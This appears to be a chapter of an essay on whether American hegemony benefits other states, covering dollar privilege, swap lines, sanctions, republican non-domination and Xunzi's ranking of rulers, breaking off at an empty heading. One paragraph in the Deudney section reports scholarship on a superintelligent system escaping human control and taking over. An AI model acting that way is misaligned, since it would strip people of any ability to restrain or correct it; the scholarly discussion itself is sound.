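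Susan Strange explained why the power to set rules benefits the state that holds it. In *The Persistent Myth of Lost Hegemony*, Strange (1987) described four structures within which governments and companies operate (security, production, finance and knowledge) and concluded that the United States dominated all of them. She called this structural power. A state that has it doesn't need to win every dispute, because others make their choices within arrangements that already favour it. If oil exporters price their oil in dollars, for example, India has to earn or borrow dollars before it can buy any, even though no American official has told it to. Strange suspected that American scholars liked the theory that their country's power had declined partly because it excused the country from responsibility for its effects on others. She still supported American leadership, and in later work she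 wanted the other rich countries to press the United States to lead for the general good again.

The dollar is a useful test of premise 4, the claim that others lose less to the hegemon than they gain from it, because economists have tried to measure what the United States earns from the dollar's position and what it loses in crises. There are no comparable figures for its alliances.

### Where the gain arises

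A reserve currency is one that central banks hold as savings for emergencies. The dollar is the main one, and exporters and banks around the world also use it to price goods and make loans. Foreigners who need dollars have to sell something for them or borrow them. Because the United States can create dollars at almost no cost, it gains from this demand in at least three ways.

The simplest benefit to the United States is seigniorage, the profit from issuing money. A hundred-dollar note costs a few cents to print, but a foreigner must give up something worth $100 to get one, and earns no interest while holding it. Foreigners hold roughly $1 trillion in American banknotes. If the United States would otherwise borrow that money at 4 percent, it saves $40 billion a year, a little over 0.1 percent of its output.

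The second gain is cheap borrowing. Foreign central banks accept low interest on US government bonds because the bonds are safe and easy to sell. If foreigners hold $9 trillion of this debt and their demand lowers the interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point, the United States saves about $22 billion a year on what it owes them. The true reduction is uncertain because we can't observe the rate the United States would pay if the dollar were an ordinary currency.

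The third gain can be much larger, and comes from earning more on assets abroad than the country pays on its debts to foreigners. A country's net foreign assets are what its residents own abroad minus what foreigners own in the country. Each year they change by roughly this amount:

trade balance + (return on assets × assets) − (return on liabilities × liabilities)

Suppose a country has foreign assets of 100 and liabilities of 120. If it earns 6 percent on its assets and pays 3.5 percent on its liabilities, it receives 6 and pays 4.2 each year. It can then import 1.8 more than it exports every year without adding to its net debt of 20. If it earned only 3.5 percent on its assets, it would have to export 0.7 more than it imported to keep that debt from growing.

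*Exorbitant Privilege and Exorbitant Duty* (Gourinchas and Rey, 2022) compares the United States to a bank, which borrows through safe deposits and invests in riskier, longer-term assets. Since 1952, bonds and bank credit have usually made up 55 to 80 percent of what the country owes foreigners. Meanwhile, shares and direct investment (ownership of foreign businesses) rose from about 40 percent of its foreign assets to about 65 percent.

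### The French complaint and Triffin's dilemma

Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, then France's finance minister, coined the phrase "exorbitant privilege" in 1965, though people often credit it to President de Gaulle. Giscard d'Estaing was unhappy that the French central bank's dollar reserves were helping to finance American direct investment abroad (Bertaut, Curcuru and colleagues, 2024, *New Evidence on the US Excess Return on Foreign Portfolios*).

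Jacques Rueff, an economic adviser to de Gaulle, called the dollar a "boomerang currency". When Americans bought more from France than they sold to it, they paid the difference in dollars. French exporters exchanged these dollars for francs at the Banque de France, which invested the dollars back in the United States. So Americans had the French goods and the use of the dollars again. Rueff compared this to a game in which "the winners return their marbles to the losers". He exaggerated a little, because France earned interest on its dollar assets and could ask for gold instead, which it often did.

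In 1960, the economist Robert Triffin warned that each extra dollar held abroad made America's promise to exchange dollars for gold less believable. This weakness, which economists call Triffin's dilemma, ended the dollar's link to gold in 1971.

Gourinchas and Rey think a version of the dilemma remains. Investors no longer worry about gold, but they could still rush to sell dollar assets if they feared the dollar would plunge. In Gourinchas and Rey's model, the danger grows as the American economy shrinks relative to the world's, because foreigners then want more safe dollar assets and each crisis costs the United States a larger share of its output.

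### How large the return gap is

Gourinchas and Rey estimate that between 1952 and 2015 the United States earned about 2.5 percentage points a year more on its foreign assets than it paid on its foreign liabilities. They reconstructed what Americans owned abroad and what foreigners owned in the United States, starting from surveys the Treasury made during the Second World War to trace enemy property.

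Gourinchas and Rey's estimate depends on how they treat a discrepancy in the official statistics. The change in the value of foreign assets over a year should equal new purchases plus price changes, but the recorded figures don't match. Counting all of the discrepancy as price changes gives a gap of 3.1 points, and counting it all as purchases gives 1.9. The main estimate splits it by type of asset. They also tried assuming that direct investment earns the same in both directions, in case companies report profits abroad to save tax. This gave a gap of about 1 point, which they consider a lower bound.

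Gourinchas, Rey and Andreolli (2025) put the gap for the same years at 1.5 to 2.7 points in *Exorbitant Privilège and Exorbitant Duty*, an updated version of the 2022 paper. The update changed the timing of the gap more than its average size. In the 2022 paper, the gap was about the same before and after 1973. In the revised main estimate, it is 1.3 points before and 3.1 after, so the privilege was fairly small when the French were complaining about it. They also raise the possibility that the privilege has long been in decline.

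Others have doubted for years that the gap is this large. Curcuru, Dvorak and Warnock (2008), in *Cross-Border Returns Differentials*, found it was near zero and argued that earlier estimates were too high because they mixed revised data that didn't fit together. More recent work uses confidential records of the individual shares and bonds that investors hold, so it depends much less on the leftover item, but it doesn't cover direct investment.

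| Estimate | Years | What it covers | Gap, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gourinchas and Rey | 1952–2015 | All foreign assets and liabilities | about 2.5 (range 1 to 3.1) |
| Gourinchas and colleagues | 1952–2015 | All foreign assets and liabilities | 1.5 to 2.7 |
| Bertaut and colleagues | 2005–2022 | Shares and bonds | 0.5 |
| Bertaut and colleagues | 2005–2019 | Shares and bonds | 1.7 |
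| Tabova and Warnock | 2003–2022 | Shares and bonds, as investors actually held them | 0 |

The last estimate comes from *Exorbitant Changes in Three Parts* (Tabova and Warnock, 2025). The paper first calculates a gap of 2.28 points from official aggregate data, assuming that foreigners still held the mix of American shares and bonds they had in 2003. Using the actual mix, which came to include many more shares, reduces the gap to 1.90. The paper then corrects for compounding. An investment that rises 10 percent and then falls 10 percent has an average return of zero, but it turns $100 into $99. Because shares are volatile and Americans held more of them abroad, this correction reduces the gap to 0.64.

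Finally, Tabova and Warnock switched to records of individual securities and accounted for when investors bought and sold. An investor who doubles a holding just before a crash earns less than the asset's average return. On this measure, Americans earned 5.02 percent a year on foreign shares and bonds, and foreigners earned 5.03 percent on American ones.

This doesn't show that the whole privilege has vanished, because American companies have persistently earned more on their businesses abroad than foreign companies have earned in the United States. But foreigners have recently done very well on American shares. *The End of Privilege* (Atkeson, Heathcote and Perri, 2025) reports that the rise in the value of those shares was the main reason America's net foreign assets had fallen to minus 60 percent of its output by the third quarter of 2023.

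For premise 4, the source of the gap matters as much as its size. Bertaut and colleagues break down their estimate of half a point. Americans gained 1.9 points by holding more shares, which usually earn more than bonds because they are riskier. They lost 1.4 points because, within each type of asset, their investments did worse than those foreigners made in the United States. So in those years, Americans' extra return came from taking risks that a French pension fund could also have taken, and not from any discount on what they owed.

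But Gourinchas and Rey also mention a model by Farhi and Maggiori in which the United States earns a monopoly profit because nobody else can supply as many safe assets. Part of the gap in returns would then be a levy on everyone who needs those assets. The gap would look the same if it were all a reward for risk, so we can't tell how much of it others are paying against their interest.

### The "exorbitant duty"

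*Exorbitant Privilege and Exorbitant Duty* (Gourinchas, Rey and Govillot, 2012) argues that the privilege the United States has in normal times comes with a duty in crises, when it loses wealth to the rest of the world. Between the end of 2007 and early 2009, its net foreign assets fell from minus $1.6 trillion to about minus $4.3 trillion. Ordinary deficits accounted for about $0.8 trillion of this. The other $1.9 trillion, or 14 percent of American output, was lost because the foreign shares and businesses that Americans owned fell sharply in value, while the government bonds that foreigners owned held their value or rose, and the dollar strengthened. Gourinchas and Rey also report a fall of 20 percent of output, which includes the deficits.

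They interpret the two findings together as insurance. Their simplest model divides the world into two equal halves, the United States and everyone else. They assume that the United States is more willing to bear risk, perhaps because its financial system handles risk better. With their illustrative values, a 20 percent fall in world output would reduce American consumption by 28 percent and everyone else's by 12 percent, while a 20 percent rise would increase them by 29 and 11 percent.

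The long-run averages already include losses in crises. If the average gap is positive, foreigners have paid more in premiums than they have got back. This is normal for insurance, and they may still think it worth the price because the money comes when they need it most. If the gap is zero, as Tabova and Warnock find for shares and bonds since 2003, foreigners got this protection free.

The 2008 crisis is a problem for the insurance theory, though, because it began in the American mortgage market, and many foreign banks were in trouble because they had bought American mortgage securities. Gourinchas and Rey reply that the origin of a shock doesn't matter to their account as long as the shock is global. It does matter to premise 4, since other countries have little reason to thank the United States for insuring them against a crisis that it started.

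The evidence for the insurance theory is also mixed. Bertaut and colleagues find that the gap between what Americans earn on foreign shares and bonds and what foreigners earn on American ones averaged minus 3.1 percentage points in global crises and plus 3.3 at other times. But the gap was plus 0.2 in 2008–09, the crisis that made the theory famous, perhaps because the average includes the recovery in 2009. Most of the negative average comes from 2020–22, which looks more like a boom in American shares than an insurance payment. Foreigners earned 13 percent a year on American shares in that period, while Americans earned 0.2 percent on foreign ones.

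### Who got dollars in 2008

Foreigners also got help that isn't counted in the figures on returns. Many European banks had borrowed dollars for short periods to buy American securities, and in 2007 lenders stopped renewing the loans. The European Central Bank can create euros but not dollars, so it needed the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) to act as Kindleberger's lender in a crisis.

The Fed did this through swap lines. A foreign central bank exchanges its own currency for dollars at the day's exchange rate and lends the dollars to its banks. On an agreed date, it swaps the dollars back at the same exchange rate and pays interest, so the Fed takes little risk. The Fed opened the first of these lines in December 2007. Lending peaked a year later at over $580 billion, about a quarter of the Fed's total assets, according to Brookings' *What are Federal Reserve swap lines*. *The Federal Reserve's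 Questionable Legal Basis for Foreign Central Bank Liquidity Swaps* (Perry, 2020) quotes a much larger figure from the historian Adam Tooze, just under $4.5 trillion up to August 2010. That total counts a loan again each time it is renewed. The European Central Bank took $2.5 trillion of it.

The Fed gave dollar swap lines to fourteen central banks. *Bankers' Trust*, a study of cooperation between central bankers, describes how the Fed turned down Iceland, India and Indonesia, and finds that personal ties between officials partly explain who got help. Quartz's *Behind the scenes during the Federal Reserve's wildest year* reproduces part of an October 2008 Fed meeting in which an official, asked about requests from other countries, replied, "We have done everything we possibly can to discourage it." The Fed reportedly refused Turkey as well.

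*Drawing the line* summarises research showing that a country's chances of getting emergency dollars from the Fed depended heavily on how much American banks had at stake there, and adds that the Fed's choices among emerging economies were also political. Emergency dollars are therefore a club good, available only to the countries the Fed selects. The Fed was also protecting the United States, since European banks short of dollars might have dumped their American securities and worsened the crisis at home. Gilpin's self-interested hegemon would give this kind of help, and it was very valuable to those who received it.

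When the pandemic began in 2020, the same fourteen central banks got lines again. Those of Canada, Britain, the euro area, Japan and Switzerland have permanent, unlimited lines. The Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19* lists caps of $60 billion each for six others, including Brazil and South Korea, and $30 billion each for Denmark, Norway and New Zealand. The lines grew from $45 billion to $439 billion in the six weeks to the end of April. Money and Banking's *Central bank to the world* finds that they clearly eased the shortage of dollars in advanced economies. The Fed also let many other central banks borrow dollars against US government bonds, but this helped only those that already owned such bonds.

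A country that can't count on the Fed to lend it dollars in a crisis has to save its own. If its government borrows at 7 percent and keeps the money in American bonds that pay 4 percent, it loses $3 a year on every $100. Poorer countries therefore often pay for protection that Switzerland gets for free, and their savings make it cheaper for the United States to borrow.

### From service to pressure

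A widely used currency also gives its issuer a way to punish people. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining where the others already are. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and shut others out (the "chokepoint effect").

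Dollar payments usually pass through banks in New York, even when a German company is paying an Indian one. Any large foreign bank therefore needs access to the American banking system, and the United States can threaten to withdraw it. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for handling dollar payments for Sudan, Iran and Cuba in breach of American sanctions. The United States has also made use of SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT's data to trace terrorist funding. In 2012, under pressure from the United States and the European Union, SWIFT cut off Iranian banks. It cut them off again in 2018, after the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran, even though the European governments still supported it.

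The European case is a problem for premise 4. European companies had lawful business in Iran, and most gave it up because they couldn't risk losing access to dollars. Sanctions can benefit other countries too, for instance by slowing the spread of nuclear weapons. But the United States decides when to use them, and no estimate of the return gap includes the value of this power or the harm it does to others.

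### Sending others the bill

Stephen Miran, who later chaired President Trump's Council of Economic Advisers and then joined the Fed's board, argues that the United States is the one losing out. In *A User's Guide to Restructuring the Global Trading System* (2024), he reasons that central banks buy dollars for safety and don't much care about the price, which keeps the dollar too high for American exporters. Gourinchas and colleagues quote his view that reserve status gives America only modestly cheaper borrowing and "the burden of an overvalued currency", which the country has to weigh against the advantages for national security.

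Miran presented several remedies as options. One was a fee on foreign governments that hold American bonds, which the Treasury could collect by withholding part of the interest. In a speech in April 2025, he called the dollar and the American security umbrella global public goods and listed ways other countries could pay for them. They could accept American tariffs without retaliating, buy more American goods, spend more on defence and on American weapons, build factories in the United States, or send money to the Treasury.

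He is right that beneficiaries can fairly contribute to the cost of a public good. His estimate of cheap borrowing also fits the newer research better than the old French complaint does. But the costs he describes fall mainly on American manufacturers and their workers. A high dollar makes imports cheaper for other Americans and helps the government borrow, so the country could use these gains to compensate those who lose. It is also uncertain how much of the trade deficit comes from the dollar's role. The United States exported more than it imported through most of the Bretton Woods period, when the dollar was already the main reserve currency.

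It is also unclear whether others owe anything for the security advantages Miran has in mind, which include the ability to impose financial sanctions far beyond American borders. Europeans who lost business in Iran because of such sanctions would be paying for the power to impose them. If the fee drives central banks out of dollars, it may help exporters, but it will raise little money and make American borrowing more expensive.

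Stephen Walt, an advocate of restraint, thinks American policy has gone beyond sharing costs. In *The Predatory Hegemon* (2026), he argues that during the Cold War the United States was a benevolent hegemon toward its close allies in Europe and Asia, because it thought their prosperity helped contain the Soviet Union. He says it became careless after 1991 and predatory under Trump. A predatory hegemon, in his sense, tries to gain more than its partner from every deal, with allies as much as with rivals. Suppose it would gain 4 and an ally 6 from one agreement, while from another it would gain 2 and the ally would lose 1. A benevolent hegemon would choose the first because its own gain is larger, but a predatory one would choose the second because it comes out ahead of the ally.

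Walt's evidence includes the July 2025 trade deal, in which the European Union accepted one-sided terms to try to keep American support for Ukraine. He also cites the $20 billion swap line that the US Treasury gave Argentina that October. Argentina was not an important American trading partner, but its president had praised Trump as a role model. The Fed decides on its own swap lines, but McGeever warns in *Fed independence spotlight shines on dollar swap lines* that the White House could influence those too, through its pressure on the Fed and its appointments to the board.

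The White House says its deals are making trade fairer for American farmers and workers. Walt answers that the gains are exaggerated, that Americans pay most of the cost of tariffs, and that much of the promised foreign investment may never arrive. If so, other countries may be losing more than the United States gains. He expects the policy to fail in the long run because it gives others a reason to depend less on the United States. Canada, for instance, wants to double its non-US exports within a decade. He also notes a threat to withdraw protection stops working if the United States never carries it out, while withdrawing the protection would leave the United States with no leverage. Toro Hardy accepts Walt's description of Trump's conduct but doubts that "hegemony" is the right word for it.

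### The dollar's standing

Countries have complained about the dollar but found it hard to stop using it. According to the International Monetary Fund's surveys, the dollar's share of foreign exchange reserves whose currency is known fell from about 70 percent around 2000 to about 57 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Most of the fall during 2025 came from the dollar's lower exchange rate, which reduced the value of the dollars central banks already had. The euro was second, with about 20 percent. In April 2025 the dollar was on one side of about 89 percent of currency trades, up slightly from three years earlier.

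Some governments have moved savings into gold, especially since the United States and its allies froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022. The market reaction to Trump's sweeping tariffs in April 2025 may matter more for the insurance theory. Share prices fell sharply after he announced them, and the dollar and the price of long-term American government bonds fell too. In 2008 the dollar and the bonds had both risen, which protected foreigners who held the bonds. One bad month doesn't refute the theory, but the protection is worth less if it fails in crises that American policy causes.

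### Premise 4 for different countries

The United States clearly benefits from the dollar's dominance. It earns a modest sum from issuing banknotes and borrowing cheaply, and in recent years it has earned between zero and a couple of percentage points more on its foreign assets than it has paid on its foreign liabilities. The dollar also gives it the power to impose sanctions, which may be worth more to it than either of these financial gains. This doesn't settle whether other countries gained overall, and the answer probably differs between them.

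Japan has almost certainly gained from the dollar's dominance. It has a safe place for its savings and an unlimited swap line, and until recently it paid little for them beyond accepting low interest. Indonesia's case is less clear. Its companies benefit from a widely accepted currency, but it has to build up costly reserves because the Fed may again refuse it a swap line. Iran has lost heavily, as the United States intended, and so have many Iranians with no say in their government's policies. Premise 4 allows for some losers as long as the others gain enough, but nobody has added up these gains and losses. The largest, such as preventing financial collapses through swap lines, are the hardest to value.

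The total would also depend on what we compare the dollar with. Almost everyone is better off with the dollar than with no common currency, because the world would be much poorer without one. But in the negotiations that led to Bretton Woods, the British economist John Maynard Keynes proposed an international currency, the bancor, that no single country would issue. It might have worked badly, since governments would have had to agree on how much of it to create. The United States, which would have had to extend most of the credit, rejected the plan, so we can't compare the dollar's record with that of a shared currency.

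## The objection that a kind master is still a master

Republican philosophers would object to American hegemony even if the dollar, the alliances and everything else the United States supplies left every country better off. Their objection is that the other countries would prosper only for as long as the United States chose to let them.

### Freedom as non-domination

Philip Pettit, the Irish philosopher who did most to revive this tradition, explains the idea in *Republicanism* (1997) with the example of a kindly slave-owner who is fond of his slave and never interferes with him. Pettit thinks the slave is still plainly unfree, because the master could change his mind tomorrow and the slave could do nothing about it. He therefore defines freedom as non-domination, which requires that nobody has that sort of power over you, rather than as non-interference, which would make the slave free.

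Pettit also argues that one party can interfere with another without dominating them. Suppose you give a friend the key to your drinks cupboard and tell her to return it only at a day's notice. If you ask for it tonight and she refuses, she interferes with you, but on your instructions. So a hegemon could enforce rules on weaker states without dominating them, as long as those states controlled the rules.

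If freedom depended only on actual interference, the slave could make himself freer by flattering his master. Pettit finds this absurd. Flattery may make the slave's life easier, but he is still at the master's mercy, and he has to flatter because of the master's power.

In "A Republican Law of Peoples" (2010), Pettit extended the idea to states, arguing that a weak state is unfree if it does well only because of a stronger state's goodwill, even if the stronger state never threatens it. The South Korean trade negotiators who gave way to the United States for the sake of the alliance were in something like this position, since the United States didn't have to threaten to end the alliance. In *The Globalized Republican Ideal* (2016), Pettit added international agencies and multinational companies to the list of possible masters.

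Pettit first made this claim for states that represent their people. Gädeke (2016), in *The Domination of States*, objects that this is too narrow, because dominating even an unrepresentative state means dominating its people, at least in their power to decide their constitution. She also denies that a foreign power can justify this by promising individuals more freedom at home. If she is right, the neoconservative programme of regime change wrongs the people it is meant to free, unless they have some control over it.

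### Why the first four premises don't answer it

The first four premises of the argument for benevolent hegemony are about what the hegemon supplies and what it takes. Suppose a hegemon brings a weak state 50 a year, with a 2 percent chance each year that it turns on that state and takes 200. The weak state does well out of this, because subtracting 4 for the risk leaves an expected gain of 46. A consequentialist treats the risk as fully counted by that subtraction. A republican replies that the 2 percent depends on the hegemon's leaders and voters, and that the weak state has no say in it.

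Some philosophers doubt that domination matters apart from the harm it risks. Pettit answers that living under a master has disadvantages even when the master does nothing. You can't plan with confidence, you have to watch the master's moods and defer to them, and everyone knows you are the inferior. A careful consequentialist can count the first two disadvantages. The third is harder to weigh, but anyone who thinks the lucky slave is wronged has some reason to take it seriously.

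The analogy with slavery is limited because a slave-owner controls nearly all of one person's life, while a hegemon controls some of a government's choices. Domination comes in degrees, and Canada's relationship with the United States is far from slavery. The objection is most serious where the hegemon could ruin the weaker country, for instance by withdrawing its only protection against an invasion.

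Under this objection, premise 5 requires that the weaker states have some control over the hegemon's power. It isn't enough that the hegemon will probably behave well, because a hegemon restrained by a decent national character, or by a belief that restraint is in its interest, still decides for itself how to use its power.

### Kant's universal monarchy

Immanuel Kant argued in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) that power can wrong people before anyone uses it. A neighbour who shares no law with me, he wrote, "harms me through this very state by existing next to me", so I may require him either to enter a common legal order with me or to move away. Kant also ruled out acquiring another state by inheritance, exchange, purchase or gift, because a state is a society of people and only the state itself may dispose of them. He opposed forcible interference in another state's constitution on the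 grounds that a badly governed neighbour does us no injury and may be a useful warning.

Kant rejected putting all states under one power as a remedy for the threat from lawless neighbours. In a passage quoted in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* (Fang, 2024), he says that separate states, even at constant risk of war, are better than one power outgrowing the rest and becoming a "universal monarchy". He argues that laws lose their force as a government's range expands, and that the result is "a soulless despotism" that finally collapses into anarchy.

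A universal monarchy in this sense didn't need a king. Fang cites a history of the term by Franz Bosbach, who found that it meant a supreme power in Europe that claimed a right to intervene in the affairs of all states. That definition fits an aggressive hegemon at least as well as it fits a world government.

Scholars disagree about what worried Kant. Pauline Kleingeld discusses the passage in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004) under the heading of a "coercively established" state of states, and she takes Kant to be objecting to the use of force to create one. If so, the objection might not apply to a hegemony that other states joined freely. Fang replies that Kant thought most states had begun in violence, so a violent origin can't be what makes a world state despotic.

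Fang finds two other reasons in Kant. A ruler with foreign rivals has to leave people free enough to build up industry and commerce, because the country needs the wealth to compete, and a ruler without rivals loses that incentive. A world state's affairs are also too remote from people's lives for them to keep arguing about them, so public debate stops checking the government. The first reason applies better to a hegemon, and resembles Kagan's remark that the Soviet Union had disciplined Americans into generosity. The second applies only weakly, because the other countries still have their own governments and politics.

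Kant's alternative was a federation of independent states. In a supplement to the essay, he contrasts a peace that despotism secures by weakening everyone with a peace that rests on the balance of the powers and their "most vigorous competition".

### Can consent justify a hegemon?

In *American Hegemony* (1994), the American international lawyer Lea Brilmayer compared a hegemon's power over weaker states with a government's power over its citizens. Liberals usually justify a government by the consent of its citizens, so perhaps the consent of weaker states can justify a hegemon. This defence is more demanding than an appeal to good results, because it gives the weaker states' own decisions some authority.

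How much authority a country's consent gives a hegemon depends on what happens if the country refuses. Suppose a country's welfare is 40 on its own and would be 55 under the hegemon's protection. If refusing leaves it at 40, its acceptance is good evidence that the terms are acceptable. But suppose the hegemon offers terms that would put the country at 30, and threatens tariffs that would reduce it to 20 if it refuses. The country accepts because 30 is better than 20, but it ends up 10 worse off than if the hegemon had left it alone, so its acceptance is not good evidence that the terms are acceptable.

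Real cases are often less clear, because a hegemon with what Strange called structural power has helped create the country's alternatives without threatening anyone.

Cuba's experience shows the weakness of past consent. In 1901, the United States refused to end its military occupation of the island until a Cuban convention wrote the Platt Amendment into the new constitution. The amendment gave the United States a right to intervene in Cuba, which it used in 1906. Most of these terms ended in 1934, but the lease on the naval base at Guantánamo Bay continues unless both governments agree to end it or the Americans leave. Cuba's present government has long demanded the land back. Even if Cubans had consented freely in 1901, it is hard to see why that consent should bind Cubans who were not born then.

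Hypothetical consent avoids that difficulty because it depends on what states would accept under fair conditions. Kant defined legal freedom similarly, as obeying only external laws "to which I have been able to give consent". He added that nobody may put another person under a legal obligation without accepting a law that could bind them both in the same way. This is a useful test of a hegemon's rules, and it counts against any rule from which the hegemon exempts itself. But hypothetical consent gives the weaker states no power. If the hegemon decides what they would have agreed to, they depend on its judgement as much as before.

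That leaves continuing consent, which a state can withdraw. In September 1991 the Philippine Senate voted 12 to 11 against a new treaty for the American naval base at Subic Bay, and the Americans left the following year. Because the Philippines could refuse, the long American presence there looks more like an agreement in retrospect. On 1 November 1956 Hungary announced that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact, and Soviet forces crushed its government within days, so Hungary's earlier signature on that treaty is weak evidence of consent.

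Even continuing consent usually comes from governments, and a dictator may agree to terms that his people would reject. Some republicans therefore abandon consent as the test of legitimacy. *Republican Policing from Consent to Contestation*, an article on domestic police forces, argues that their legitimacy depends on whether the people they police have adequate means to contest arbitrary interference. The same standard suits a hegemon, because weaker states might have effective ways to challenge what it does even though nobody can choose to live in a world without a strongest state.

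### Mutual restraint without a master

Daniel Deudney, an American political scientist, gives the fullest republican account of security among states in *Bounding Power* (2007). He thinks people are endangered both by anarchy, in which nothing stops others from attacking them, and by hierarchy, in which nothing restrains the ruler who protects them. An argument for hegemony that mentions only anarchy leaves out the danger from the hegemon. Deudney's remedy, which he calls "negarchy", is an arrangement in which the members restrain one another so that neither danger develops.

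Deudney's main example is the United States between 1787 and the Civil War. The states gave up separate foreign policies and the right to fight each other, but they kept their own militias and had equal votes in the Senate regardless of size. The federal government had only a small army. This union was meant to prevent any member from becoming dominant, whereas Ikenberry's institutions limit a state that remains dominant.

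The example also shows that stopping states from dominating each other does not by itself help the people whom those states, or their citizens, dominate. The same union protected slavery in the states that wanted it, and ended in a war over it.

Deudney argues that the more damage people can do to each other, the more restraint they need. Neighbouring villages can destroy each other with simple weapons, while distant continents once could not. Nuclear weapons can reach the whole world, so in his view the great powers now need the kind of mutual restraints that only neighbours used to need.

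Deudney and Devanshu Singh applied this tradition to superintelligence in "Bounding Superpowers" (2024), an essay in *Isonomia Quarterly* on controlling such systems, public safety and republican constitutionalism. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the essay among works arguing that whoever reaches superintelligence first could take over the world. They quote its claim that such a system would have powers traditionally ascribed "to gods and God". They add that a state with a decisive lead could turn international anarchy into hierarchy, and that if the system escaped human control, it might rule in the state's place.

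On Deudney's account, this would be the worst kind of change. Mutual restraint works only if each side can restrain the others, and no one could restrain a state that was able to disarm everyone else. Any bargain would therefore have to come before one side had that power. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience during that period as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

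Restraining the system itself may be harder still. Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, notes that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and the people they rule are roughly similar in intelligence. He treats non-domination under a permanent gap in ability as an unsolved problem. He is writing about rule by an AI system, but people in a country without superintelligence might face much the same problem with a government that had it.

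### One master or several

Defenders of hegemony can reply that every possible world order contains unequal power. The philosopher Thomas Simpson makes a similar objection to Pettit's theory in general. He argues that however well the law protects you, enough of your fellow citizens could combine to overpower you, so by Pettit's standard nobody is ever free. Small states are likewise exposed to combinations of other states. If some domination is unavoidable, world orders should be compared by how much of it they permit, and an order without a leader may expose weak states to several masters at once.

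Poland's fate shows that several masters can be worse than one. From the 1760s it was in effect a Russian protectorate, but it was still a country. In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria each took part of it. Russia and Prussia took more in 1793, and in 1795 all three divided what was left. Estonia joined NATO in 2004 largely out of fear of Russia. A distant protector that might lose interest seemed much safer than a neighbour that had annexed the country within living memory.

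A weak state can also benefit from having several strong states to deal with. In July 1956 the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan Dam, and the Soviet Union later financed it. With only one possible lender, Egypt would have had to accept American terms or do without. Rivalry helps the weak state if the strong ones compete for its cooperation, but not if they agree to divide it among themselves. Which of these happens depends a good deal on geography.

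The reply therefore refutes the view that removing the hegemon would make weak states free. But it justifies a hegemon only to the extent that the hegemon reduces domination overall. Estonia is better off with a protector, and would be better off still if the protector couldn't abandon it at will. Weak states' need for protection is not a reason to deny them more control.

### What adequate control would require

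Weaker states can control a hegemon by speaking up, leaving, blocking decisions or appealing to someone independent. Each method fails in a different way.

Voice is the easiest for the hegemon to grant. Regular meetings and access to its legislature let allies object before a decision, but the hegemon can listen and then do what it had planned anyway. Pettit's test in *Just Freedom* (2014) is whether a people's representatives can talk straight to those of other peoples, without having to flatter or grovel. A small ally that can object only in private, and only in flattering terms, fails that test.

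How much the power to leave protects a state depends on its best alternative. Suppose membership of the hegemon's order is worth 30 to a state and life outside is worth 5. The hegemon can take up to 25 before the state gains by leaving. If other states build an arrangement worth 20 to that state, the hegemon can take only 10. Middle powers that build such an arrangement therefore protect the weak states that join it and also those that stay with the hegemon.

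A veto is stronger, but it can destroy the institution that grants it. In Poland's old parliament, a single member could block all legislation. Russia and Prussia bribed members to use this power, which helped keep the country too weak to resist partition. A veto held by a group of weaker states, and limited to matters such as changing the rules or using force on their territory, would be harder to buy and could not block ordinary business. It still would not stop a hegemon from acting outside the institution.

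Independent review can restrain a hegemon when the winning side has a way to enforce the decision. In 2003 the World Trade Organization ruled against American steel tariffs. The European Union was ready to put tariffs on about $2 billion of American goods, and President Bush withdrew the steel tariffs within weeks. Antigua also won a WTO case against American restrictions on online gambling. In 2007 arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, an amount the United States could easily ignore, and Antigua never got the market access it had won. The ruling might have been worth more to Antigua if other members had been allowed to retaliate on its behalf.

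The hegemon must also be unable to shut down the body that reviews its actions. From 2017 the United States blocked every new appointment to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, and in December 2019 the body no longer had enough members to hear cases. Most other WTO members wanted it to continue, but appointments required every WTO member's agreement.

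## Chinese moral realism: humane authority against hegemony

American defenders of hegemony usually treat a well-behaved hegemon as the best that weaker states can hope for, but an older Chinese tradition ranks hegemony second, below rule by a leader whom people follow because he is just. Xunzi, a Confucian philosopher, set out this ranking in the third century BCE, near the end of the Warring States period, when rival kingdoms were fighting over the lands of the declining Zhou dynasty. Yan Xuetong, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has turned Xunzi's ranking into a modern theory called moral realism.

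### Xunzi's ranking of rulers

Xunzi sorted rulers by how they gain power over others, as Kallio (2026) explains in *China's ancient statecraft and the future of the global order*. A true king (*wang*) relies on justice and propriety, which lead people to accept his rule. A hegemon (*ba*) keeps his word and respects the law, which wins him allies. The lowest kind of ruler (*qiang*) uses intrigue and force to take whatever territory he can.

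"Hegemon" is the usual translation of *ba*, but it misleads English readers. The *qiang guo* chapter of Xunzi's book, in the Chinese Text Project's English version, describes the hegemon as a ruler who "values laws and loves his people". Another translation uses "lord-protector", which is closer to the role these rulers played. The standard example is Duke Huan of Qi, who led an alliance of seven states in 651 BCE. He was strong enough to make other rulers listen, but they also trusted him to keep his promises.

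Mencius, an earlier Confucian, thought a hegemon used force and only pretended to be benevolent. Xunzi disagreed. He thought a trustworthy hegemon was much better than anarchy and, with good advisers, might become a true king. Modern Chinese usage is closer to Mencius's, so when Chinese officials condemn "hegemonism" they mean bullying.

Xunzi argued that a society without ranks falls into strife, and he wanted ranks among states too. Yan's *How Do Xunzi and Kautilya Ponder Interstate Politics?* reproduces the scheme that Xunzi attributed to the ancient kings, in which a people's duties depended on its distance from the royal domain. The domain itself made offerings every day. Peoples further out sent tribute once a year under a treaty, and the most distant came only when a new king took the throne.

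### Leadership as the cause of rise and decline

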